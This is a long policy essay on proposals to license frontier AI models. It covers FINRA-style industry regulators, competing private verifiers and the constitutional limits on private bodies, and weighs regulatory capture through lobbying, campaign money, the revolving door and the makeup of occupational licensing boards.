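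Hassabis writes that questions about values, meaning and the economy after artificial general intelligence should not be left to technologists alone, and that every part of society must help answer them. One could defend his board as dealing only with the technical part. That defense is reasonable for a laboratory that measures whether a model can find flaws in software, but less convincing for a board that can hold back a whole generation of models. A delay could protect some people from harm while depriving others of a useful medical discovery, and how to weigh one against the other isn't a technical question.

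### Who would hold the authority

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency like the FAA, with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. So he and Hassabis both accept that Washington should regulate their companies, and differ mainly over who should have the authority. Sam Altman also asked the Senate for a government agency in 2023, which puts him closer to Amodei.

An FAA-style agency would answer to voters through the president. A body like FINRA could hire faster and pay better, and a new president would find it harder to replace its whole leadership. Neither guarantees the public a seat on a governing board, since the FAA is run by a single administrator and the seats on a private body's board would depend on its bylaws.

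The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a July 17 Bloomberg report that White House officials were also reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body might have reported to the SEC. That would be convenient because the SEC has supervised private regulators for decades, but its staff know about markets and company accounts rather than biological weapons.

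Hassabis told Axios that he had briefed the administration, other AI executives and European officials before publishing his essay, and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. The administration has so far taken a different approach. Under the September accord and the deadlines it announced in December, each company hires its own auditor, and no common body oversees them all.

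### How far the comparison holds

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that a FINRA-like body could be a reasonable answer. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They raise five problems that the body's designers would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

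On independence, the paper compares the plan to credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies whose debt they grade. Investors lost faith in those grades during the 2008 financial crisis. The paper says FINRA addresses this problem with a public majority on its board, but warns of "composition drift," in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Less than four months later, FINRA asked to give up its public majority.

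The small number of AI companies makes the funding problem worse. A regulator funded equally by 3,000 firms would lose about 0.03% of its budget if one left, while a regulator funded equally by six AI developers would lose 17%. Large brokers actually pay far more than small ones, but no AI regulator could easily lose a sixth of its budget. A developer that could stop paying after an unwelcome decision would have considerable power over later decisions. Congress could largely prevent this by making the fees compulsory and setting them by a formula unrelated to test results, such as a percentage of revenue.

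Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further and would separate defining "safe," building test equipment, and running the tests. AI companies could pay for shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organization that runs benchmarks, but they could not fund decisions about what counts as safe. This division seems sensible because a company that funds test equipment gains little control over the results, but may gain a lot by funding the people who set the passing standard. However, taxpayers or foundations would have to cover part of the cost, which gives up some of the appeal of an industry-funded body.

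An AI licensing body's tests could produce information that is itself a national security asset, such as exactly how a model breaks into power stations. FINRA's examinations of brokerages have never done so. The body would also hold unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Hassabis would have it work with federal agencies and the national laboratories, where many staff already have security clearances. That would help protect the results, but public members without clearances might have to vote based on a summary. One remedy is to help public members get clearances as soon as they are appointed. Another is to let them vote on matters that needn't be secret, such as how long reviews last and which harms the tests cover.

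The paper's concern about legitimacy is partly international, since Brussels or Tokyo may not accept safety standards from a body that American companies fund. The paper also argues that the American public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Tests before release are poorly suited to predicting job losses, but they can cover privacy and children's safety. A parents' representative on the board might ask why the body tests a chatbot's knowledge of viruses but not its conversations with 12-year-olds. Hassabis's list of tests leaves room for this under "other high-risk domains," but someone on the board would have to propose it.

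In the voluntary stage, the body would have weak access to models. Developers now let outsiders test models at their own discretion, one release at a time and usually under confidentiality agreements. A company with a worrying model could decline, so the body would learn least about the models that most needed testing. Compulsory review would solve this if the law also gave testers a right to see the model's inner workings and enough time to study them. Testers would still be scarce, because most people with the right skills already work for AI companies. That is one of the better arguments for using industry money to pay high salaries.

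The last problem is that AI testers have no standard like the market price, which a FINRA examiner can compare with what a customer paid at the same minute. A developer may also change a model after it passes. Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every three months and keeping some of them secret, so that developers can't train models to pass them. Even with such tests, a young AI body would probably have to use more judgment than FINRA does, so it would matter more who sits on its board.

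### What the law lets a private body decide

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can hand to private organizations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal set working hours that their competitors had to follow. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which producers only proposed prices and a government commission could approve, change or reject them.

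FINRA's rules fit the second pattern because the SEC approves them. Its punishments have been harder to defend. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities in an expedited proceeding, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the case. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in showing that a private body could not exercise so much power without government review. The decision was preliminary and did not affect the rest of FINRA's work.

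Another federal appeals court was more favorable to FINRA in June 2026. It rejected the argument of Eric Smith, the founder of a brokerage's parent company, that FINRA had no authority over him because he had never registered with it. But InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the judges also questioned whether regulators can decide such cases without a jury. The Supreme Court had already held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of fraud by the SEC are entitled to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil fines. An AI body that imposed large fines through its own hearings could expect the same challenge.

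Under the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, a private body could keep a model off the US market by failing it. If the decision took effect before any government official reviewed it, the developer could argue much as Alpine did. The simplest solution is for the body to test the model and recommend a decision, and for an official to make the decision. The official would need enough expert staff to disagree with the recommendation sometimes, or the review would be a formality.

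This would take time, and a developer could lose most of its lead over competitors while it waited, so it would probably rather negotiate with the private body than appeal. Congress could set a short deadline, such as ten working days, and decide in advance whether the model stays off the market if the official misses the deadline. Keeping the model off the market would be safer, but it would let a slow or hostile official easily block a release without giving a reason.

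FINRA's appeals mostly serve firms and brokers that it has punished or turned away. A similar process for AI would do little for people outside the industry when the licensing body approves a dangerous model, because the developer would not appeal. An AI law could also let a state attorney general or a consumer group appeal approvals. It would probably have to limit these appeals, for example by requiring new evidence, because otherwise a competitor could use a friendly group to delay a rival's model.

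### Competing private verifiers

Government could also license several private regulators and let them compete. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Under their plan, government would set the outcomes, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its license.

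Suppose the government decides that a model must not give a novice significant help in making nerve gas. One private regulator might hire chemists to question the model, while another might build software that tests it with a million questions overnight. If the software worked better and cost less, developers would switch to it, and the first regulator would have to improve. An agency with one official test would have less reason to look for a better one. Elected officials would still decide which outcomes to require, which is what most concerns the public.

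Dean Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system. Government-authorized private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This isn't licensing, because a developer could operate without the certificate and forgo the protection. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill from state Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered a similar bargain. The attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," and certified developers would have gained a defense against some injury claims.

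The bargain gives companies a good reason to take part, and a careful developer may deserve some protection from lawsuits over a criminal's actions. But someone who lost their savings to a scam that used a certified model might be unable to recover money from its developer, even though they had no say in the certification. That is a strong argument for giving consumers a vote on the standards, or for limiting the protection to harms that the certifier tested for.

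Competition also lets developers shop for a lenient verifier, a problem that credit rating agencies had. If one verifier fails one model in ten and another fails one in fifty, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. The draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would both license private auditors, and developers would have the same incentive under either bill if they could choose their own. An official could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, but that would also remove most of the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

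Hadfield and Clark would rely on government to catch lenient verifiers by checking results. This should work for frequent harms such as scams, because officials could compare complaints about each verifier's clients. It would work badly for rare disasters. A verifier with useless tests for biological weapons could keep a clean record for ten years because nobody had tried to build such a weapon. The government could check more directly by giving every verifier a model in which officials had hidden a dangerous ability, and suspending the license of any verifier that failed to find it.

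## How companies can come to dominate a licensing body

Private verifiers competing for business would be tempted to please the developers who pay them. A government agency has no customers to lose, but economists have argued for half a century that it can still end up serving the industry it regulates. They reason that a few companies with a lot at stake will work harder to influence an agency than millions of people who each have a little at stake. AI companies already have several ways to influence government. Licensing would make that influence more valuable to them, and it would also give politicians a way to punish companies they dislike.

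### Why small groups win

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." A common view at the time was that governments regulated mainly to protect the public. Stigler thought that keeping out competitors was often worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, which attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let in a single new major carrier since 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although truckers were carrying far more freight.

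Voters allow this even though they greatly outnumber truckers. Stigler's explanation drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a compact group of producers will organize more successfully than a mass of consumers (ProMarket, 2021).

Suppose dropping a safety test would save six AI developers $50 million each but expose 200 million people to scams that cost them an average of $3 each. The public would lose $600 million and the companies would gain $300 million. Each developer could still sensibly spend $5 million lobbying against the test, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it to save $3. Even people who cared would be tempted to leave the work to others, since they would get the same protection either way. The six developers face that temptation too, but each can easily see whether the other five are helping.

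Some AI harms are likely to get more attention than others. The parents of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm have a lot at stake and may well organize. People who each pay slightly more for insurance because of a biased model probably won't notice.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his famous claim. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, and tested this on 11 occupations, including barbers, dentists and embalmers. More than half of the results were not statistically significant, though those that were all went in the direction he expected. A later essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, in which rules that improve health or safety can still favor large firms. This version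 seems a better guide to AI licensing, since a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could be well worth having and still be a heavy burden for a start-up.

### What policy experts have seen

Most attempts to influence policy happen in private, which makes them hard to measure. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues therefore held 17 anonymous interviews with people who had seen such attempts. They spoke in January and February 2024 to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts from the EU or Britain. Nobody they approached worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

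| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, so a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. By that standard, most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. Most of those who worried about the future feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger critics of licensing usually stress.

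The counts reflect what 17 well-placed people noticed, not which channels changed a law. They are also almost three years old. No interviewee thought companies were trying to shape the structure of a future regulator, but Hassabis has since proposed one and said who should sit on its board. Researchers have also become more alarmed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law.

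### Information and access to models

A licensing agency needs information to judge a model, and most of that information belongs to the developer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, and that the dominant companies who supply the expertise have their own interests. Companies can also publish less about their models. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

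Suppose an agency wants to know how often a chatbot gives children dangerous advice. The developer has the conversations and decides which to include and what counts as dangerous, so it could produce a reassuring figure without lying. Outside testers could check the figure, but a tester who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about getting access to the next model.

A license could reduce this problem, because the agency could refuse permission until it got the data. Under a voluntary system, officials have to stay on good terms with the companies to get it. Even with a license, someone at the agency would have to know what data to ask for.

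### Setting the agenda

Companies can also influence which questions officials ask. Several people interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, had become the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. The disclosure laws that states passed after these interviews fit this description fairly well.

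The same staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A parents' group might ask a licensing body whether a chatbot is safe for a 12-year-old and receive 40 pages on the error rates of the chatbot's content filter. Some of those details would be relevant, but discussing them can easily leave out how much risk to children is acceptable, which parents are able to discuss.

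Outside scientists could help, but many depend on the companies. Few universities can afford the computing power to study large models, so their researchers often work with industry, and think tanks depend on donations. Wheeler's article against licensing, for example, ends with a note in which Brookings names Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors and states that they had no influence on the article. That may well be true, but an agency looking for public members might struggle to find experts without ties to the companies.

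Campaigners can also distort the agenda. The R Street Institute applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI. In the theory, both groups support a ban on selling alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it removes their legal competition. On this account, safety groups can persuade lawmakers that a danger needs strict controls, and large companies can then shape the controls to suit themselves.

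### Jobs on the other side

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. When she left, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she had overseen agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. According to Concordia, she is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that she favored Anthropic while in government. But officials who negotiate with a company may know that it could later offer them a job, even if nobody mentions it.

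AI companies hire from both parties. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, keeps a list of former Biden officials in the industry, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), which was last updated in September. According to Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump officials in 2026, and OpenAI has hired at least three.

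Former officials can also be effective lobbyists. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former high-level French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

A licensing body would make former officials more valuable to AI companies, since they would know how it judges applications and which staff member to call. The simplest remedy is to ban officials from working for license holders for a few years after they leave. But few people have the right skills, and some of the best would probably refuse a government job that kept them out of their own field afterward.

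### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost double its earlier spending, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Anthropic almost tripled its spending to $3.53 million. In the third quarter, the two companies and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

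These are small sums for such companies, and much of the lobbying has nothing to do with safety. Even so, $7.5 million a quarter would pay a hundred people $300,000 a year each. Few consumer groups could send that many people to discuss AI with Congress.

Election spending is far larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by the election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

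The AI industry's political donors disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two political networks spent more than $21 million on opposite sides of one House primary in New York. Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, lost that race to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

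The money bought surprisingly little in November. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent a combined $250 million, and that most of what they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested seats in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming.

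Voters can evidently resist a well-funded industry when they care about an issue and can see what the industry is doing. A licensing body's decisions would usually be much harder for them to see. If it raised the permitted failure rate on a safety test from 1% to 2%, no candidate would run an advertisement about the change, and most commenters would probably work for the companies subject to the test.

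### The cost of complying

A rule can help large companies even if they never lobbied for it. If getting and keeping a license costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Peltzman's examples include the Food and Drug Administration's requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. He also points to the banking rules Congress passed in 2010, which cost so much to follow that many small banks left the business.

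In both cases the public got something in return. Drugs that don't work are expensive too, and bank failures had just caused a financial crisis. A cost that falls more heavily on small companies is a good reason to simplify a rule, but it does not by itself show that the rule is bad.

### Would a license protect the leading companies?

Wheeler thinks it would, and so do the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023). Their combined argument has four premises, some much stronger than others.

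**A license by definition shuts out everyone who lacks one.** Wheeler saw the effects at the FCC, where licenses to use the airwaves created near-monopolies, and the holders used their profits to gain political influence. But two nearby radio stations can't broadcast on the same frequency, so the FCC had to limit the number of licenses. An AI agency could license every developer that met the standard, as states do with drivers. Wheeler himself points out that AI models are not scarce the way airwaves are. The comparison to the FCC would be much closer if a law capped the number of licenses or let existing holders object to new applicants.

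**Small developers would suffer most.** A compute threshold answers much of this by exempting them. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a capable open model was Falcon, which its developer trained on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips over 60 days, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. Each chip can do at most about 312 trillion operations per second, so the whole run used no more than:

384 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × (5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

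That is about 160 times below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in *Certified Safe* and 16 times below ControlAI's. Few companies train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and those that do can generally afford lawyers. One economist told Wei and colleagues that worrying about regulatory barriers to entry makes no sense for "billion-dollar training runs." This argument is weaker for a new company that has just raised enough money for its first large model, because a six-month wait for a license could use up much of that money.

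Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument against licensing is that it will stop working as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. They conclude that a license could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years at most, unless governments monitored computing very closely. But a few years could be valuable if governments used them to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines. A license that developers could easily ignore would also be unlikely to keep out competitors. At most, it might deter an honest start-up while a criminal or a foreign developer carried on, which would be bad but less sweeping than shutting out competitors in general.

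**The protected companies would gain even more power over policy.** Kapoor and Narayanan expect license holders to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Concentration would cause other problems too. If thousands of apps relied on the same model, one security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected by every other employer's.

These are real dangers, but most of them already exist without licensing. The cost of computing has left a handful of developers at the frontier, and when no regulator makes the decisions, those developers do. Anthropic, for example, made its own decision to place secret limits on Fable. A regulator that companies may come to dominate should therefore be compared with a market in which they already make the decisions. A captured regulator could still be worse than none, because it would make competition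 illegal and falsely reassure the public, but an independent one could overrule a company before its product hurt anyone.

Some warnings about capture also serve the people who make them. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate warnings are sincere, and their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Dean Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors. He worries more that other groups, including lawyers, health care companies and media companies, could sway a central AI regulator. A bar association, for example, might ask the regulator to stop chatbots from giving legal advice, which would protect some people from bad advice but leave others without any advice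 they could afford.

### Developers that publish their weights

Licensing could be hardest on developers that let anyone download their models' weights. A threshold would exempt most of them, but a developer near the frontier could not recall a published model, check who was using it, or stop people from removing the safeguards. A law that required every license holder to do these things would in effect ban publishing the weights of powerful models. Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit, so their advice on these conditions deserves some suspicion.

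Kapoor and Narayanan think that such a ban would make AI less safe, because experience in computer security suggests that dealing with weaknesses openly works better than hiding them. Wheeler has mixed feelings about open models because they can make medical research cheaper but also help people produce fake videos. He doubts that a license could control them, and compares them to pirate radio. When he ran the FCC, it shut down a station that consisted of a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

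The comparison works for using a published model but not for training one at the frontier, which takes a large data center that is hard to hide. An agency that wanted to stop a dangerous model from spreading would have to act before its developer published the weights. It could treat open and closed developers fairly by asking each what harm its model could do in the form people will receive. For an open model, testers would first remove the safeguards, as some users will. If the model still passed, its developer could publish it without promising a recall, which nobody could carry out. Some open models would fail where closed models with the same abilities passed, because releasing them openly would be riskier.

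### When officials abuse the license

Companies have reason to fear the government as well. Stigler opens his paper by calling the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry", and a power to refuse licenses would make the threat much more specific. Suppose the head of an AI company funds candidates whom the president opposes. An official who refused the company a license for that reason would invite a lawsuit. It would be safer for the official to keep asking for more tests while competitors caught up, much as NASD's New York dealers stalled unwelcome applicants.

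An official could also use a license to influence what a model tells people. China's tests already cover speech that undermines the state. The First Amendment would make an openly political test hard to defend in an American court, but a vague condition such as "balanced answers" could have a similar effect. A developer worried about its license might adjust its chatbot's answers about the president without being asked.

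AI companies already depend on the government's goodwill for contracts and approvals. The Campaign Legal Center describes the current administration as openly transactional, and argues that the industry's donations to President Trump's 2025 inauguration clearly gained it influence over policy. The Center campaigns for stricter limits on political money, and a favorable policy that follows a donation does not prove that the donation caused it. But a company that needs a license every time it releases a model would have a much stronger reason to donate. Its competitors might then donate too, for fear that officials would hold it against them if they didn't.

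Rules that keep companies out of a licensing body do not protect it from influence by the president or the security agencies. A board of nine professors who had never owned a share in an AI company would be independent of the industry, but if the president could fire them all, they would still have to consider what the president wanted. They would also need technical help, and if they refused to take it from the companies, they would probably get much of it from the security agencies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in the Council on Foreign Relations article that a badly designed body could become an "intelligence-community subsidiary." An intelligence agency might prefer to keep a model's ability to find software flaws secret so that it could use the flaws itself, while a hospital would want them fixed.

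Industry fees would make it harder for a president to cut off the licensing body's funding, but they could give the companies more influence over it. Fixed terms would protect its members from both the president and the companies, if the courts allowed such terms. The amount of discretion the rules leave to officials may matter just as much, because an official with wide discretion has more ways to reward friendly companies and threaten hostile ones. If the law required the body to name the test a model had failed and give the score to a court, a judge could at least check whether the model had failed it.

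## What existing licensing boards show about industry and public members

The United States already has about 1,800 licensing boards for doctors, barbers, engineers and other workers, so economists' warnings about capture can be checked against experience. License holders control most of these boards, and some boards have used that control to shut out competitors. It is much less certain that adding public members to a board changes its decisions. The most careful study found no measurable effect on how often medical boards discipline doctors, but none of the boards it covered had a public majority. Arizona gave several boards a public majority in 2020. The FDA and the FAA judge complicated products, so they resemble an AI regulator more than a barbers' board does.

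### License holders usually have the majority

Rebecca Haw Allensworth's *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) was the first complete count of these boards. Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, identified 1,790 state boards and examined the law behind each one. For 1,515 of them (85%), the law requires most members to hold a license that the board issues. About 78% of the boards can also write rules, so members often set the requirements for their own future competitors.

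Some boards license more than one occupation. California's veterinary board had four veterinarians, a technician and three public members, so license holders had a majority although veterinarians alone did not. Excluding such mixed boards, the share falls to 69%. The higher figure is the better guide if different kinds of license holders vote together. AI developers on the same board would compete for customers, but they might well agree that a safety test costs too much.

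License holders have even more control in practice. Allensworth also read minutes from more than 80 boards and found that vacancies were common, especially in public seats. Connecticut left a public seat on its shorthand reporters' board empty for five years. License holders had four of the nine seats on a Maine radiology board, but vacancies left them as three of its four members. Physician assistants held four of the nine seats on their Massachusetts board but were the majority at 84% of its meetings from 2014, partly because other members were absent. South Carolina does not let the public member of its dentistry board vote on licensing exams. These examples show how public seats can lose influence, though 80 boards are too few to show how often this happens.

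Allensworth told Freakonomics that a board decides who may enter a profession and whose conduct warrants losing a license. Her later book, *The Licensing Racket*, argues that boards often do the second job badly. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes the "grand bargain" behind these boards, in which a profession polices itself in return for freedom from government interference. In her account, boards are often harder on people who work without a license than on licensed colleagues who hurt someone. An AI board could likewise hold up a start-up's first model while approving an established developer's risky update.

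### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

The best-known case of a board shutting out competitors involved teeth whitening in North Carolina. Dentists there started offering it in the 1990s, and by 2003 spas and salons were doing it for less, according to ABMP's *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices rather than injuries. The law required six of the board's eight members to be practicing dentists, according to Rosch's *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, the FTC's opinion in the case.

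The dental board sent at least 47 letters to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, some of which warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. Antitrust News & Notes (2011) reports that recipients stopped offering the service, ended leases with shops that offered it, or refused to sell those shops supplies. The dental board also told the state's cosmetology board that only dentists could whiten teeth, and the cosmetology board posted the notice on its website. In 2010, the FTC filed a complaint charging that the dental board had made whitening more expensive and harder to find.

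The dental board replied that it was a state agency, and that federal antitrust law generally does not apply when a state itself chooses to limit competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board six to three. When active members of an occupation control its board, the board is immune only if the state has clearly expressed the policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out, according to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*. North Carolina's law did not mention teeth whitening, and no state official had reviewed the letters. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the risk of "self-dealing" was too great without supervision by disinterested officials, as WFAE reported in *Dentists Have No Right To Limit Who Can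 Whiten Your Teeth* (2015).

Active supervision requires the supervisor to examine the substance of a decision as well as the procedure. The supervisor must be able to veto or change the decision, and may not be an active member of the occupation. An unused power to intervene is not enough. In North Carolina, an official would have had to ask whether the law made teeth whitening part of dentistry, and could have stopped the letters if it didn't.

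Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that a board created by state law is part of the state, whoever sits on it, and that the Court's majority had not defined "controlling number." The definition still matters because dentists could outnumber public members at most meetings of a board that by law has a public majority.

More than a dozen lawsuits against other boards followed within about two years, according to Allensworth. In one, a company offering medical appointments by phone and video challenged a Texas rule requiring doctors to meet a patient in person first. But the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* found that very few states had changed their boards or their supervision to comply.

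The ruling would apply to a state AI board if people from AI companies held a controlling number of its votes. The proposals in New York and California gave them a minority, so the ruling probably would not apply to those boards. Nor would the ruling apply directly to a federal agency, because the immunity it concerns belongs to the states. It also deals only with limits on competition. A board of AI executives that approved every dangerous model would not be restricting anyone's business, so antitrust law would offer little help.

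### Do public members change decisions?

Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, studied 65 medical boards in four years between 1993 and 2003. They compared each board's disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors across those years as its membership, staff and legal status changed. This removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as a long tradition of strictness.

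The boards took about seven actions per 1,000 doctors in an average year. The share of members who were not doctors had no statistically significant effect on that number, or on the number of doctors who lost their licenses. When a board became independent of other state departments, it took 1.66 more actions per 1,000 doctors, an increase of about 24% over the average. Each additional full-time employee per 1,000 doctors added about 0.28 actions per 1,000 doctors.

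This is fairly discouraging for supporters of public seats, but the study can't show what an outside majority would do, because no board had one. On most of the boards, outsiders held between 10% and 30% of the seats. According to the study, boards usually decided almost unanimously, which should have given even a small minority some influence. A count of punishments also can't show whether a board punished the right doctors.

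Law and Hansen acknowledge that an earlier study, by Andrew Dolan and Nicole Urban, found the opposite. Using data from 1960 to 1977, Dolan and Urban concluded that boards with more outside participation disciplined doctors more often. They did not examine changes within each board over time, so the states that appointed outsiders may already have been stricter. The different time periods may also explain the conflicting results. In the mid-1960s, boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year. By the 1990s, malpractice suits, consumer groups and the press were pushing boards to act, so adding a public member may have had less effect on discipline.

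Public members may matter more for decisions about who can enter a profession. Across the fifty states from 1986 to 1993, public members on medical boards tended to be associated with entry requirements that had an educational justification. Requirements that were harder to justify were associated with more independent boards and with campaign contributions from medical associations. Independence from the state therefore seems to help a board discipline its profession, but also to make it easier to keep newcomers out. An AI licensing body would have to handle both discipline and entry, so independence alone would not determine whether it served the public.

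The evidence on cosmetology is weaker. Slivinski (2020), in *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index*, ranked state boards by how many seats went to license holders and beauty schools instead of the public. In the eight states with the most industry control, a new cosmetologist needed an average of 435 days to complete required training, compared with 385 nationally. Slivinski warns that this doesn't prove the boards caused the difference, since states that favor strict requirements may also favor industry-controlled boards. In most states, the legislature sets the training hours, not the board. The paper counts all eight boards as having no public members, but its table shows one on Oklahoma's.

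Graddy and Nichol (1989), in *Public Members on Occupational Licensing Boards*, examined a different outcome, the reforms legislatures pass. These reforms are only an indirect measure of how a board votes on licenses, since a public member could help bring about a new law without ever winning a board vote.

Numbers can also miss what happens in a discussion. *Public Members*, an article about medical boards, describes a Virginia case in which patients had received only some of their medication and several needed more doses. The doctors on the board did not think the offense was terrible, but the public members imagined being the patient and were appalled. A board member named Leming recalled that the nondoctors often brought the board "back to this planet called Earth." He helped persuade the legislature to raise the number of public seats from 2 of 17 to 4 of 18 in 2001. One case chosen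 by an admirer proves little, but it suggests that public members can bring a different view of how serious a harm is.

### Why a public seat may carry little weight

Most public members are outnumbered. Of the 50 cosmetology boards that Slivinski lists, only three have a public majority and seven have no public member. A usual quorum rule requires a minimum number of members, regardless of whom they represent, so a board can often meet and decide while every public seat is empty.

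Public members also know less about the profession than the other members do. One who doubts an auditor's work on an accountancy board may have to ask the board's accountants whether the doubt makes sense. Public members usually have no staff of their own, and board meetings may be a small part of their working lives. Arizona, for example, pays members of its massage board $100 a day.

The public member also lacks a constituency, meaning an organized group that chose her, briefs her and notices how she votes. If a dentist on a dental board supports a rule that other dentists hate, their association will probably tell him. Few patients know that the board has a public member, let alone how she votes, so even a conscientious public member has to guess what the public wants.

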